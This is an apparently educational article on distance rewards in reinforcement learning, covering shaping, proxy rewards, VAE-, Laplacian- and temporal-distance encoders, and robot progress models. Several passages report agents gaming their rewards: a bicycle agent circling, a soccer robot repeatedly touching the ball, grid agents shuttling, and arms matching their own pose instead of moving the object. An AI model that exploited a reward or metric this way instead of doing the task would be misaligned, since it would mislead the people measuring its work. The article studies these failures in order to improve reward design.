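# Learned distance rewards in reinforcement learning: how they are built, mis-scaled and exploited

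## Task reward, shaping reward and proxy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. The designer defines the task by deciding what earns reward. Often the simplest way to do this is to reward the agent only when it reaches the goal.

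Agents tend to learn slowly from a reward like this, so designers commonly add a reward for getting closer to the goal. In a simulated maze, they can compute the distance from coordinates. A robot that has only a camera has no coordinates, so designers may train a neural network to compress each image into a short vector, then measure the distance between the vectors for the current view and the goal. Both methods produce a distance reward, a reward that depends on the distance between the agent's current state and the goal. Such a reward can make a hopeless learning problem manageable, but it can also teach the agent something other than the task.

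### A grid with one goal

A small grid is enough to define the terms. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) train agents on a nine-by-nine grid whose outermost cells are solid, which leaves a seven-by-seven square inside. The agent starts at cell (1,1) and has 324 steps to reach the goal at cell (7,7). Their version has a wall or a line of lava across the middle, with one opening. The example here removes that barrier, so the inner square is open, and the agent can step up, down, left or right.

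The agent's current cell is the *state*, and a step in one of the four directions is an *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "go right as far as possible, then go down". One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*. The *task reward*, which defines what the designer wants, is 1 for the step into the goal cell and 0 for every other step. Together these form a Markov decision process. As Laud (2004) explains in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, "Markov" means that the best action depends only on the current state, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.

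The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use 0.99. The shortest route on the open grid takes 12 moves, so the reward of 1 comes after 11 steps of delay and the return is 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90. An agent that arrives on its fiftieth move gets about 0.61, and one that never arrives gets 0.

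A *value function* gives each state the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards under a particular policy. An *optimal policy* has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Under an optimal policy on the open grid, a cell that lies d moves from the goal has the value 0.99 to the power d − 1, which is 1 for a cell beside the goal and about 0.90 for the start. Value here depends only on distance to the goal, which is why a distance reward seems a natural choice. The agent begins without knowing these values and has to estimate them from the rewards it collects.

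### Why a reward for success alone teaches slowly

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. On the open grid, a random walk from the start takes about 250 moves on average to reach the goal. The move that reaches the goal has a reward of 1, and every earlier move has a reward of 0. A reward that is the same at almost every step, like this one, is called a *sparse reward*.

In a grid this small, most random episodes of 324 steps would reach the goal. In an open square of fifty by fifty cells, a random agent would need about 25,000 moves on average. With the limit still at 324 steps, almost every episode would contain only zero rewards. An episode that ended near the goal would score the same as one that never left the first corner, so the agent would have no basis for preferring either. Most tasks of interest are much larger, and Laud points out that the number of states grows exponentially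 with the number of features that describe a state.

Even if the agent succeeds once, it still has to work out which of its moves deserve the credit. This is called the temporal credit assignment problem. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), illustrates it with a simulated rider who turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other, then back again, and falls over. The penalty arrives after the last turn, though the first may have caused the fall.

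Randløv's agent had to balance a bicycle, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling. At each step it received the bicycle's lean, how that lean was changing, and the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was seven metres. On average over 40 agents, learning to balance took about 500 falls. Randløv blames the slow learning partly on the sparse evaluation, but she also considers the sparseness an enormous practical advantage. The person training the agent only has to say which states are good and which are bad, and doesn't need to know the right action. A designer who adds more guidance gives up some of that freedom, because the guidance depends on a view of how to do the task.

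Balancing is also a fairly easy case, because a random rider falls over almost at once and so the informative event, the fall, happens often. In a goal-reaching task the informative event is success, which a random agent may never achieve.

### Paying for progress

Shaping is a term from the psychology of animal training. Laud describes an animal that must learn to press a lever for food. The trainer could wait for it to press the lever by accident, but it learns faster if the trainer feeds it whenever it approaches the lever. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), give the example of a dog that has to fetch slippers. The dog earns a reward first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up.

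In reinforcement learning, a *shaping reward* is an extra reward that the designer adds to the task reward to speed up learning. After each step a function F looks at the move and returns a number, and the agent trains on

task reward + α × F

where α, the *shaping weight*, sets how much the extra reward counts. On the grid, F might be +1 for a move that reduces the distance to the goal and −1 for a move that increases it. The very first move now carries information. A reward that varies from step to step like this is a *dense reward*.

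Laud measures the improvement from shaping by the reward horizon, the delay between taking an action and being able to estimate its value accurately. With a sparse reward, the agent may have to finish a whole episode before it can judge its first move. Laud's ideal shaping reward equals the benefit of being in the new state rather than the old one, and it shortens the horizon to a single step. Designers seldom know this benefit, so they use the change in distance as a guess.

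In Parr's account of animal training, the trainer gradually changes the reward structure as the learner improves, so a dog that can fetch slippers no longer gets a biscuit for walking into the closet. Reward shaping in its plainest form departs from this analogy because the shaping reward F stays fixed throughout training. A dog trained this way might keep walking in and out of the closet to collect biscuits instead of fetching the slippers.

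### Added to the task reward, or used in its place

Designers either add a distance reward to the task reward, which is shaping proper, or train the agent on the distance reward alone. These two uses are easily confused. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey of twelve families of methods, distinguishes additive shaping from reward replacement and notes that in classical shaping, designers still judge the result by the original objective.

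A learned distance sometimes replaces the task reward because nothing in the system can detect success. If the goal is a photograph of a tidy table, a program can compute how closely the current view resembles the photograph, but it may have no other way to detect that the table is tidy. The distance between the view and the photograph is then a *proxy reward*, a measurable reward that stands in for the task reward and only partly agrees with it.

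When a distance reward is added to the task reward, the agent is still rewarded for reaching the goal during training. The added reward may change which policy is best, although one family of shaping rewards has been proved not to. When the distance reward replaces the task reward, the agent optimises only the distance. If getting closer by that measure doesn't lead to success, the training signal doesn't reflect the failure, and the designer finds out by watching the agent afterwards.

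The border between a shaping reward and a proxy is not sharp, because an added reward can outweigh the task reward. Suppose an agent on the grid earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0.05 per step for standing near it. Over 324 steps, standing near the goal earns about 16 before discounting. The added reward is nominally a shaping reward, but the agent will behave much as if the task reward were absent.

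Mixing up the two uses also makes the evidence hard to interpret. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2019 study by Trott and colleagues in which straight-line distance misled agents in mazes. The reward came mainly from the negative distance to the goal at the end of each episode, so it is hard to tell whether the problem was the straight-line measure or how the agent received it.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

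The best-known failure of a distance reward comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place at the same time. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

Circling was a sensible strategy under that reward. The agent receives reward during the part of each loop when the bicycle points towards the goal, and loses nothing when it points away. Each loop returns the bicycle to where it started, so the agent can go round again and collect more. Riding straight to the goal yields the reward for approaching it only once.

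Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate this effect for their grid. Suppose a bonus rewards any reduction in straight-line distance, as a fraction of the starting distance, but does not penalise an increase. An agent that shuttles between two neighbouring cells then gains about 0.118 per round trip, which takes six actions including turns. Without a time limit, and with a discount factor of 0.99, shuttling has a total discounted value of about 2.0. A direct trip to the goal earns at most 1 in approach bonus and a little under 1 in task reward, and discounting reduces both, so shuttling can be the better policy. In their experiment, no agent learned the task in 20 training runs with a bonus of this type. The algorithm was capable enough, since it learned a grid of this kind faster than from the goal reward alone when it received a shortest-path distance in a form that does not reward loops.

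Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, report a similar case with a robot that was learning to play soccer. Its designers gave it a bonus for touching the ball, and it learned to touch the ball repeatedly instead of playing. The mistake is the same, although the bonus was not strictly a distance reward. Touching the ball is usually a step toward something useful, but the robot received the bonus for every touch, whether or not anything useful followed.

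### What can be wrong with a distance reward

In the bicycle case, the distance was accurate, and the bicycle did get closer when the agent earned reward for getting closer. The fault was in the form of the reward, which let the agent collect reward without making lasting progress. Ng and colleagues trace well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that are not potential-based, meaning that they do not come from the change in a single number attached to each state.

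A correctly formed reward can still mislead an agent if the *distance* is wrong. If a wall blocks the straight line to the goal, an agent rewarded for reducing straight-line distance can get stuck against the wall, where every available move would increase that distance. *Keeping Your Distance*, the 2019 paper by Trott and colleagues, concludes that simple distance-to-goal shaping often fails because it leaves learning open to such local optima. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a drone study in which no flight at the highest speed succeeded with straight-line distance, while 43.75% succeeded with a distance that took the obstacles into account. The better distance in that study could be computed from a map, but a learned distance can have errors that no one has mapped.

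The scale of the distance reward also matters, because the agent learns to maximize the sum of its rewards regardless of which part the designer cares about. If the distance reward is too small, it provides no guidance, and if it is too large, the agent pursues it at the expense of the other rewards. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares shaping methods on a humanoid robot, warns that naive shaping rewards can conflict with the desired behaviour and produce erratic performance without proper tuning.

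Faults of form and scale can easily occur together. *Sight Over Site* (2025) trains a robot to find a good viewpoint for inspecting an object. At every step, the robot earns one reward for moving towards the best viewpoint and another for facing the target. The paper describes the agent staying where it is and turning to face the target, since that alone earns positive reward. The designers scale the facing reward down whenever it is positive, so that the agent does not fixate on it and fail to navigate. This reduces the reward for staying in place but does not remove it.

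## How a distance reward is built from a learned representation

When the agent has only a camera, the usual recipe for a distance reward has five steps:

1. Collect observations, often by letting the agent act at random.
2. Train an *encoder*, a network that turns an observation into a short vector. The space in which these vectors lie is the *latent space*.
3. Encode the current observation and the goal.
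4. Compute the distance between the two vectors.
5. Turn the distance into a reward, most simply by putting a minus sign in front of it.

Comparing the two images pixel by pixel works badly, though it needs no encoder. Suppose a robot has to push a small dark puck to a marked spot on a white table. Once the puck no longer overlaps the spot, the pixel difference is the same whether the puck is five centimetres away or fifty, so a push in the right direction doesn't increase the reward. The robot's arm also covers far more pixels than the puck and dominates the comparison.

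### RIG: distance between compressed images

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) introduced RIG, an early system that follows the whole recipe. RIG trains a robot arm to reach positions and push objects, using only an image to specify each goal. The agent gets no task reward during training, so the distance is a proxy reward, not a shaping reward.

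RIG starts by collecting images under a random policy, 100 of them for a simple reaching task and 10,000 for the other simulated tasks. It then trains a variational autoencoder (VAE) on them. A VAE is a pair of networks. The encoder maps an image s to a Gaussian distribution over latent vectors z, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension. The decoder takes a vector drawn from that distribution and tries to reproduce the image. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

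−β × KL( q(z|s) ‖ p(z) ) + E[ log p(s|z) ]

The expectation on the right measures how well the decoder reproduces the image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the encoder's output q(z|s) differs from a fixed distribution p(z), the *prior*. The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. For one dimension, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A dimension that carries no information about the image can have μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes its divergence zero. A dimension with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a divergence of about 3.8, so using it improves the objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than β times that amount. Nair and colleagues set β to 5 and found values between about 1 and 10 effective.

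The two terms together structure the latent space. The KL term keeps the vectors close to the origin, and the decoder works from a noisy sample, so images with overlapping distributions have to look roughly alike. A plain autoencoder has neither constraint, and its training gives the distances between vectors no particular meaning.

After training, RIG drops the noise and uses the mean as the latent state, z = μ(s). It encodes the goal image in the same way to get z_g, and the reward is

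r = −‖z − z_g‖

In a two-dimensional latent space, a current state z at (0.5, −1.0) and a goal z_g at (0.5, 0.2) give a reward of −1.2. If the arm pushes the puck so that z moves to (0.5, −0.4), the reward rises to −0.6. The reward reaches its maximum of 0 when the two vectors are equal. The policy also takes z and z_g as its inputs.

### Why the plain distance won

Nair and colleagues first considered a Mahalanobis distance, which gives each dimension its own weight. They used the encoder's precision, 1/σ², as the weight. This has an attractive interpretation, because for a Gaussian encoder the log probability of the goal vector given the current image is

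−½ Σ (zᵢ − z_g,ᵢ)²/σᵢ² + terms that do not depend on the goal

For given variances, a smaller Mahalanobis distance therefore means that the goal vector is a more probable encoding of what the camera sees now.

In practice, the ordinary Euclidean distance, which weights all dimensions equally, performed better. Nair and colleagues suspect that small variances made some rewards very large. A gap of 0.5 in a dimension with σ = 0.1 contributes a distance of 5, and the same gap with σ = 0.01 contributes 50. The encoder also computes σ separately for each image, so the reward can jump between two frames even if the means barely change.

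The comparison changed only RIG's reward. Performance was measured over five random seeds by the final physical distance between the objects and their goals, which the agent never received in training. On a simulated pushing task, Euclidean latent distance did much better than the Mahalanobis version and led to faster learning than pixel error. Across three simulated tasks, Euclidean distance matched or beat both alternatives. A separate baseline used distances in a plain autoencoder's latent space and often produced no meaningful behaviour, but it also differed from RIG in how it chose its goals.

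On a real robot arm, RIG learned to push a puck from about 25,000 samples. In 15 test runs, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its goal, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline that used pixel error. The system had no access to the puck's true position during training, so the experimenters measured these distances by hand. In a simulated task with two pucks, RIG outperformed an agent that received the true object positions and a reward based on them. Nair and colleagues think the reward based on true positions probably contained local minima, as straight-line distance does when a wall stands between an agent and its goal.

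### Invented goals and a changing encoder

Computing the reward from vectors also lets RIG reuse its data. If an action moved the arm from s to s′, it would have done so whatever the goal was, and only the reward would differ. When RIG draws a stored transition for learning, it can therefore swap in another goal and recompute −‖z′ − z_g‖ without new interaction.

Half of the substitute goals are random vectors from the latent space, and the other half are states that the arm reached later in the same episode, a strategy from the earlier method hindsight experience replay. Random goals are easy to draw because the VAE's vectors approximately follow a known distribution. RIG fits a Gaussian to the encodings of its training images so that the random goals match those encodings more closely. It also draws its practice goals from this Gaussian, and these are the "imagined goals" in its name. In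 the pushing task, relabelling with either source of substitute goals alone was far better than no relabelling, and the equal mixture was best by a large margin.

A VAE trained only on images from random behaviour may assign arbitrary vectors to scenes that a more skilful policy reaches, so RIG periodically trains the VAE further on a mixture of old and new images. Each update changes the reward function, so the same view and goal can earn a different reward afterwards. RIG reduces this problem by storing observations and recomputing rewards with the current encoder.

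The evidence that this fine-tuning helps is indirect. The experiment starts with an untrained VAE and trains it every 3,000 steps on all the images collected so far. This produced a good policy and did far better than leaving the VAE untrained. The result suggests that the initial set of images is unnecessary, but it does not isolate the benefit of fine-tuning an already trained encoder.

### Encoders that preserve reachability

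The VAE's objective doesn't include actions or time, so two images get nearby vectors because they look alike, whether or not the agent can easily move from one situation to the other. Other encoders learn from the order of an agent's observations, so that latent distance partly reflects how hard it is to get from one to another.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, treat the environment as a graph. Each state is a point, and the strength of the link between two states depends on how often a randomly acting agent steps from one to the other. The *graph Laplacian* is a matrix built from these links, and its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues place strongly linked states close together. Computing the eigenvectors directly is impractical when there are too many states to list, so Wu and colleagues train a network φ on sampled states instead. They minimise what is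 known as the graph-drawing objective:

½ E[ ‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖² ]

where u is a state that the agent visited and v is the state that followed it. This term pulls consecutive states together. On its own it has a useless solution, which is to put every state at the same point, so they add a repelling term, multiplied by a weight, for pairs of states u and v drawn independently:

E[ (φ(u)·φ(v))² − ‖φ(u)‖² − ‖φ(v)‖² + d ]

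Here d is the number of latent dimensions. The squared dot product is smallest when the two vectors are at right angles, and subtracting their lengths pushes both vectors away from zero.

For example, two cells on opposite sides of a wall have nearly identical coordinates, but the agent never steps directly from one to the other. The attracting term therefore pulls them together only through the chain of cells that leads around the wall.

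Wu and colleagues used an equal mixture of latent distance and the sparse task reward, because the distance alone changed too little near the goal. In a single room, every distance reward they tried beat the sparse reward. In a two-room maze and a harder maze, the Laplacian mixture clearly outperformed the alternatives, including the same mixture with distance in raw coordinates. Those two mixtures differ only in the representation, so comparing them isolates its effect. The advantage also held for a simulated point mass and a four-legged "ant" in 3D mazes.

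A distance reward can also use an encoder trained by prediction. In *Predictive Coding for Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards*, Lu, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) train an encoder to summarise a few consecutive states and pick out the true later state from a set of decoys. In grid mazes, the latent distance correlated strongly with the length of the shortest route. For continuous control tasks, they add −‖z − z_g‖² to the reward, but the agent still acts on the raw state, unlike in RIG. They argue that errors in the embedding do less harm in the reward, where they partly cancel over many steps, than in the policy's input.

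### Predicting the number of steps

A more direct approach is to train a network to predict the *temporal distance* between two states, the number of steps that separates them. On the open grid, this number determines each cell's value.

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, define it as the expected number of steps that the current policy takes from one state to another, given that it visits both in the same episode. The training labels cost nothing. If the agent was in state sᵢ at step 20 and in state sⱼ at step 65, the label for that pair is 45. The network minimises the squared error

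½ E[ ( d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i) )² ]

over pairs from recent episodes. Training alternates between fitting d to the policy's latest behaviour and improving the policy with −d(s, g) as the reward. The alternation matters because the distance belongs to a policy. A randomly moving agent on the grid wanders a good deal between two corners that are 12 moves apart, and its distance estimates include the wandering. As the policy gets more direct, so do the labels.

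An agent that simply steps to the neighbouring state with the smallest distance can fail, because the distance is defined only over episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. Hartikainen and colleagues give the example of a short path that often ends in a trap and a longer one that always succeeds. The short path has the smaller distance however rarely it works, so an agent that greedily reduces the distance will take it. Using the distance as a reward makes the agent minimise the sum of distances over time, which also penalises it for being stuck far from the goal. With this method, a real robotic hand learned to turn a valve by 180 degrees in eight hours, from camera images and ten human judgements about which outcome was closest to the desired one.

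*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) trains a temporal distance without extra interaction with the environment. Its agent, LEXA, learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, and trains the distance on pairs of images from sequences that this model generates. Pairs from one short sequence don't include distant states, so LEXA also pairs images from different sequences and labels them with the maximum distance.

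They compared this distance with a simpler one, the cosine of the angle between the two latent vectors, which mostly reflects visual similarity. The success rates, in per cent, depended heavily on the kind of goal:

| Task domain | What the goal image specifies | Cosine | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | pose of the robot's own body | 73.1 | 36.7 |
| Quadruped | pose of the robot's own body | 56.1 | 31.4 |
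| RoboBins | positions of an arm and two blocks | 45.8 | 69.4 |
| RoboKitchen | state of kitchen objects | 6.0 | 37.5 |

Mendonca and colleagues' explanation is that the robot can change its own pose in a few steps, while moving an object takes many. Visual similarity puts a large weight on the robot's position, so the agent learns to match that and ignore the objects. Temporal distance puts more weight on the objects because they take longer to move. When the goal is a body pose, visual similarity is already a good measure, and the agent doesn't have to learn a distance from scratch. A designer therefore has to know what the goal consists of to choose between the two.

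### Aligning demonstrations

The encoder can learn the stages of a task from recorded demonstrations of the task done correctly. *Wish You Were Here* (Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues, 2021) uses an objective called temporal cycle consistency. The search starts from a moment in one demonstration, finds the moment in a second demonstration with the nearest latent vector, and then finds the moment in the first demonstration whose vector is nearest to that one. If the encoder has aligned the demonstrations properly, the search returns to the moment where it started. The demonstrations can differ in speed and length because the objective matches stages rather than clock times.

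The reward is 1 when the distance ‖z − z_g‖ falls below a small value ε and 0 otherwise. It gives less guidance per step than RIG's reward, but the method combines it with relabelling, taking the substitute goals from the demonstrations. On four simulated tasks, the hardest of which has two arms plug in an audio jack, this encoder performed almost as well as features an expert designed by hand, and better than a β-VAE, whose training ignores the order of events.

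### From a goal image to a goal sentence

A goal image is awkward when many arrangements would count as success. Some recent systems accept a sentence instead, using existing networks trained on large collections of images and text. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of measuring how well a camera image matches a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open".

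One way is to have a vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, describe the scene. A text encoder then turns the description and the goal sentence into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. The other way uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that places images and texts in a shared latent space, and skips the description. The CLIP score for a state s is

Φ(s) = 0.7 × sim(image, goal sentence) − 0.3 × sim(image, first image of the episode)

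The subtracted term penalises views that still resemble the start. The method follows RIG but uses a sentence instead of a goal image and an off-the-shelf encoder instead of the VAE.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on 24 frames from six successful episodes, checking whether the reward was positive from each frame to a later one. CLIP got 13 of 18 transitions right and the best description-based versions got 12, which is too small a gap to rank them. The difference in speed is clearer, with CLIP taking about 5 milliseconds per frame and the description-based versions about 2 seconds. CLIP's score rose steadily throughout only two of the six episodes. The description-based scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. Given a command such as "Open the drawer", the vision-language model tended to repeat the command's wording in its description before anything had moved, which inflated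 the score. One prompt allowed the answer "No actions completed", and the model gave it for every frame.

The full reward adds a bonus that switches on near completion:

R = r_base + β × σ(Φ) × (1 + ΔΦ)

Here r_base is either Φ or its change since the last step, ΔΦ is any increase in Φ, and β is a weight unrelated to the VAE's β. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at a threshold, by default Φ = 0.7. This default suits the CLIP score poorly. If the similarity to the first image is not negative, the CLIP score cannot exceed 0.7, so σ never exceeds one half, and at Φ = 0.4 it is only about 0.05.

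In the training experiments, Zhang and colleagues added Reward-Zero to dense, hand-designed rewards. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk to a target with a higher success rate than with the hand-designed reward alone. This result supports using Reward-Zero as a supplement, but the experiments did not test whether a sentence could replace the hand-designed reward. Although CLIP is fast, Zhang and colleagues computed the signal only once every 25 steps by default.

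### Progress models for robots

Much current robotics research uses a network trained specifically to estimate how much of a task is done. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of these models, classifies them by how they represent the current state, how they specify the goal and what they output. The output may be a probability of success from one image, a completion percentage from a video, or a ranking of two attempts.

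The training targets are quantities related to temporal distance. Those listed in *Grana* (2026) include the signed number of frames between two moments and the time remaining. In a successful 200-frame video of a robot folding a cloth, frame 150 has 50 frames remaining, or a progress of 0.75. As with Hartikainen and colleagues, the label comes from the recording itself, but the recording can be someone else's demonstration instead of the agent's own practice.

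Elapsed time is a poor label for progress when the demonstration includes mistakes. In a 200-frame demonstration, frame 150 would be labelled three-quarters done even if the robot had just dropped the cloth. *Grana* therefore builds its progress curves from marked boundaries between subtasks and judgements of the quality of each action. After a failure, the curve falls back to its value at the start of the current subtask. In a task of four equal subtasks, a failure during the third would return progress to 0.5.

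Other models differ mainly in what they compare. *RARM* (2026) uses a small network to estimate how far the current view has advanced along a single successful demonstration. The network is trained once, on general-purpose videos with a temporal-order objective, and needs no robot data. According to *ProcVLM* (2026), Robo-Dopamine predicts relative jumps in progress from several camera views and combines them into a dense reward. Another model, Robometer, learns from both progress labels on single frames and comparisons between whole attempts.

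*Event2Reward* (2026) uses a model that takes in much more than RIG's encoder: the written instruction, an image of the starting scene, a short stretch of recent video and, optionally, a goal image. The recent video helps it detect when the robot has stalled or undone earlier work. The model is a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. It assigns a probability to each of a set of progress values between 0 and 1, and the estimate is the average of these values, weighted by probability. If it gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the estimated progress is 0.51. *Event2Reward* uses this estimate as a potential, so the agent earns reward for changes in estimated progress.

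## When the learned distance misjudges how close the goal is

A distance reward helps only if a smaller distance means fewer steps to the goal. None of the encoders described so far guarantees this. A VAE places images by appearance, a Laplacian encoder places states by how often a random agent steps between them, and a progress model copies the timing of its demonstrations. The resulting distances usually agree with the number of steps, but the errors can be large enough to reward the agent for moving away from the goal.

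### Distances that rise on the way to the goal

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, found that Wu and colleagues' Laplacian encoder often fails over longer routes. The encoder had seemed to solve the problem of walls, since it pulls two cells together only through the chain of cells that connects them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues plotted the latent distance along routes to the goal in two grid mazes and two continuous ones. On some stretches the distance rose as the agent got nearer, so an agent trained on the negative distance would lose reward for making the right move.

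The effect appears even in a corridor of five cells with the goal at one end. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, one for each of the two smallest eigenvalues above zero. One dimension changes steadily along the corridor, while the other has the same value at both ends and the opposite sign in the middle. The plain distance counts both dimensions equally, so the middle cell, which differs from the goal in both, seems further away than the far end, which differs in only one.

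| Steps to the goal | Plain distance, 2 dimensions | Rescaled distance, 2 dimensions | Rescaled distance, all 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent walking from the far end gains no reward from its first move and loses reward on its second. Adding dimensions doesn't fix the plain distance. With all four dimensions, any two different cells are √2 apart. The same is true in any connected graph when the representation includes every eigenvector.

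The repair is to divide each dimension by the square root of its eigenvalue:

φ(s) = ( v₂(s)/√λ₂, v₃(s)/√λ₃, …, v_d(s)/√λ_d )

Here vᵢ(s) is the entry for state s in the i-th eigenvector and λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The list starts at 2 because the first eigenvector has the same value everywhere. Patterns that change slowly across the environment, such as the contrast between the two ends of the corridor, have small eigenvalues, and dividing by a small number gives them more weight. The two eigenvalues in the corridor are about 0.38 and 1.38, so the end-to-end dimension now counts nearly twice as much as the other, which is enough to put the cells in the right order.

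When all the dimensions are included, the square of the rescaled distance between two states is proportional to their *average commute time*, the expected number of steps that a randomly moving agent takes to get from one to the other and back. In the corridor, the commute times between the goal and the other four cells are 8, 16, 24 and 32 steps, and the squared distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With fewer dimensions the match is approximate, but the omitted terms have the largest eigenvalues and contribute least. Wang and colleagues used ten dimensions for grids of 391 and 611 states.

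The repair requires each output of the network to match one particular eigenvector. Wu and colleagues' objective does not ensure this, because any rotation of the correct answer scores equally well. Rotation leaves plain distances unchanged, but it mixes the dimensions that the repair has to rescale separately. An earlier paper by the same group, *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), had addressed this by giving the dimensions different weights in the objective, so that only the eigenvectors themselves minimise it. The similarity between learned and true eigenvectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.22–0.31 to 0.78–0.99.

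The 2022 study tested the rescaled distance as a reward by training agents on an equal mixture of task reward and latent distance, as Wu and colleagues had. With the rescaled distance, agents reached the same performance in fewer than half the steps they needed with the plain one. Plain distances from the exact eigenvectors did no better than learned ones, so the network's approximation error doesn't explain the gap. But rescaling also changes the size of the distance reward relative to the task reward, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the better ordering.

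Commute time still differs from the length of the shortest route because it includes the random agent's wandering. It is also the same in both directions, so it can't represent a move that the agent can't undo. For example, a robot can knock a glass off a table in one step but can never restore it. Wang and colleagues expect this limitation to cause difficulties in robot control and many video games.

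### Encoders that favour whatever fills the image

A VAE's reconstruction term adds up errors over the whole image. If a robot's arm covers 300 pixels and a puck covers 12, with similar contrast, then drawing the arm in the wrong place adds about 25 times as much error as misplacing the puck. Training therefore pushes the encoder much more strongly to record the arm's position precisely than the puck's. The agent can then collect much of the available reward by copying the arm's pose from the goal image, without touching the puck.

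Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *ROLL*, measured this bias on five simulated tasks. They trained one VAE on the whole scene and another on images of only the object. To make the object images, their system subtracts the static background, then removes the arm with a second network trained on images of the robot moving alone. They plotted each VAE's latent distance against the true distance between the object and its goal. The object VAE followed the true distance much more closely and steadily in all five tasks, although the only evidence they give is the plots, without correlation coefficients.

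The resulting policies differed as the plots suggest. ROLL was compared with Skew-Fit, a successor to RIG that computes its reward from a whole-scene VAE. In two pushing tasks with obstacles, the goal image could show the arm and the puck in different places. In those cases, Skew-Fit's policy lined up the arm and left the puck where it was, while ROLL's policy lined up the puck. ROLL learned faster and finished closer to the goal in four tasks, and the two methods finished equally close in the fifth, opening a door. In the obstacle task where the arm often hides the puck, ROLL did not learn at all when the scene VAE replaced the object VAE. ROLL also uses the object VAE to represent the goal, so this test does not isolate the effect of the reward.

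LEXA's results fit the same explanation, because cosine distance did better when the goal was a body pose and temporal distance did better when it involved objects. In the block tasks, Mendonca and colleagues found the difference mainly when the robot had to move two blocks. The gap was wider in the kitchen, which they attribute to there being more objects, which are also harder to see than the blocks.

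Temporal distance reduces the bias towards the arm but may not remove it. In *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020) point out that the arm's position is a strong predictor of how many steps separate two images. A network can therefore predict this number fairly accurately while ignoring the objects. To correct this, they add training pairs in which the arm is in nearly the same position but the images come from different recordings, so the objects have probably moved. They find these pairs by comparing the robot's joint angles. The arm provides almost no information about the distance in these pairs, so the network has to use the objects.

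MBOLD uses the distance to choose between predicted sequences of actions, not as a reward for training a policy. It outperformed earlier ways of scoring predicted images by at least 50 per cent in relative terms on every task. Its lead was largest on the hard versions of the tasks, which are the most relevant here because the arm has to make a detour to move the object before the arm can take up its final position.

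### States outside the training data

Training constrains an encoder's output only on images like those in the training data. When the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, the latent vector depends on how the network extrapolates, and it may be close to the goal's vector even when the state is far from the goal.

Tian and colleagues explain that a network trained to predict temporal distance only on goals that the agent later reached will underestimate the distance to goals it cannot reach. If the longest recording has 50 steps, no label is larger than 50, so training never teaches the network to predict more than 50, even for a goal in a sealed room. One remedy is LEXA's rule of labelling images from different sequences with the maximum distance. When Mendonca and colleagues removed these pairs in the block environment, the agent learned more slowly, and the pairs proved important for the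 hardest tasks. But the rule is crude, because two images from different sequences may show states only a few steps apart.

Recordings of random behaviour can also make a temporal distance too large, because the step counts include the wandering. MBOLD avoids this by learning a value function with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The optimal value is then γ^d, where d is the fewest steps still needed after the current action. With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.35 corresponds to about ten steps. This method can combine the useful parts of different recordings into a route that no single recording contains.

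The Laplacian distance can handle some unevenness in the data. Wang and colleagues collected data from random agents, varying how often the agents started in dead-end rooms. Moderate unevenness hardly affected the distances or the agents trained on them. At the most extreme setting, the random agents left a large area unvisited, the graph of states split into disconnected pieces, and the distances became unreliable.

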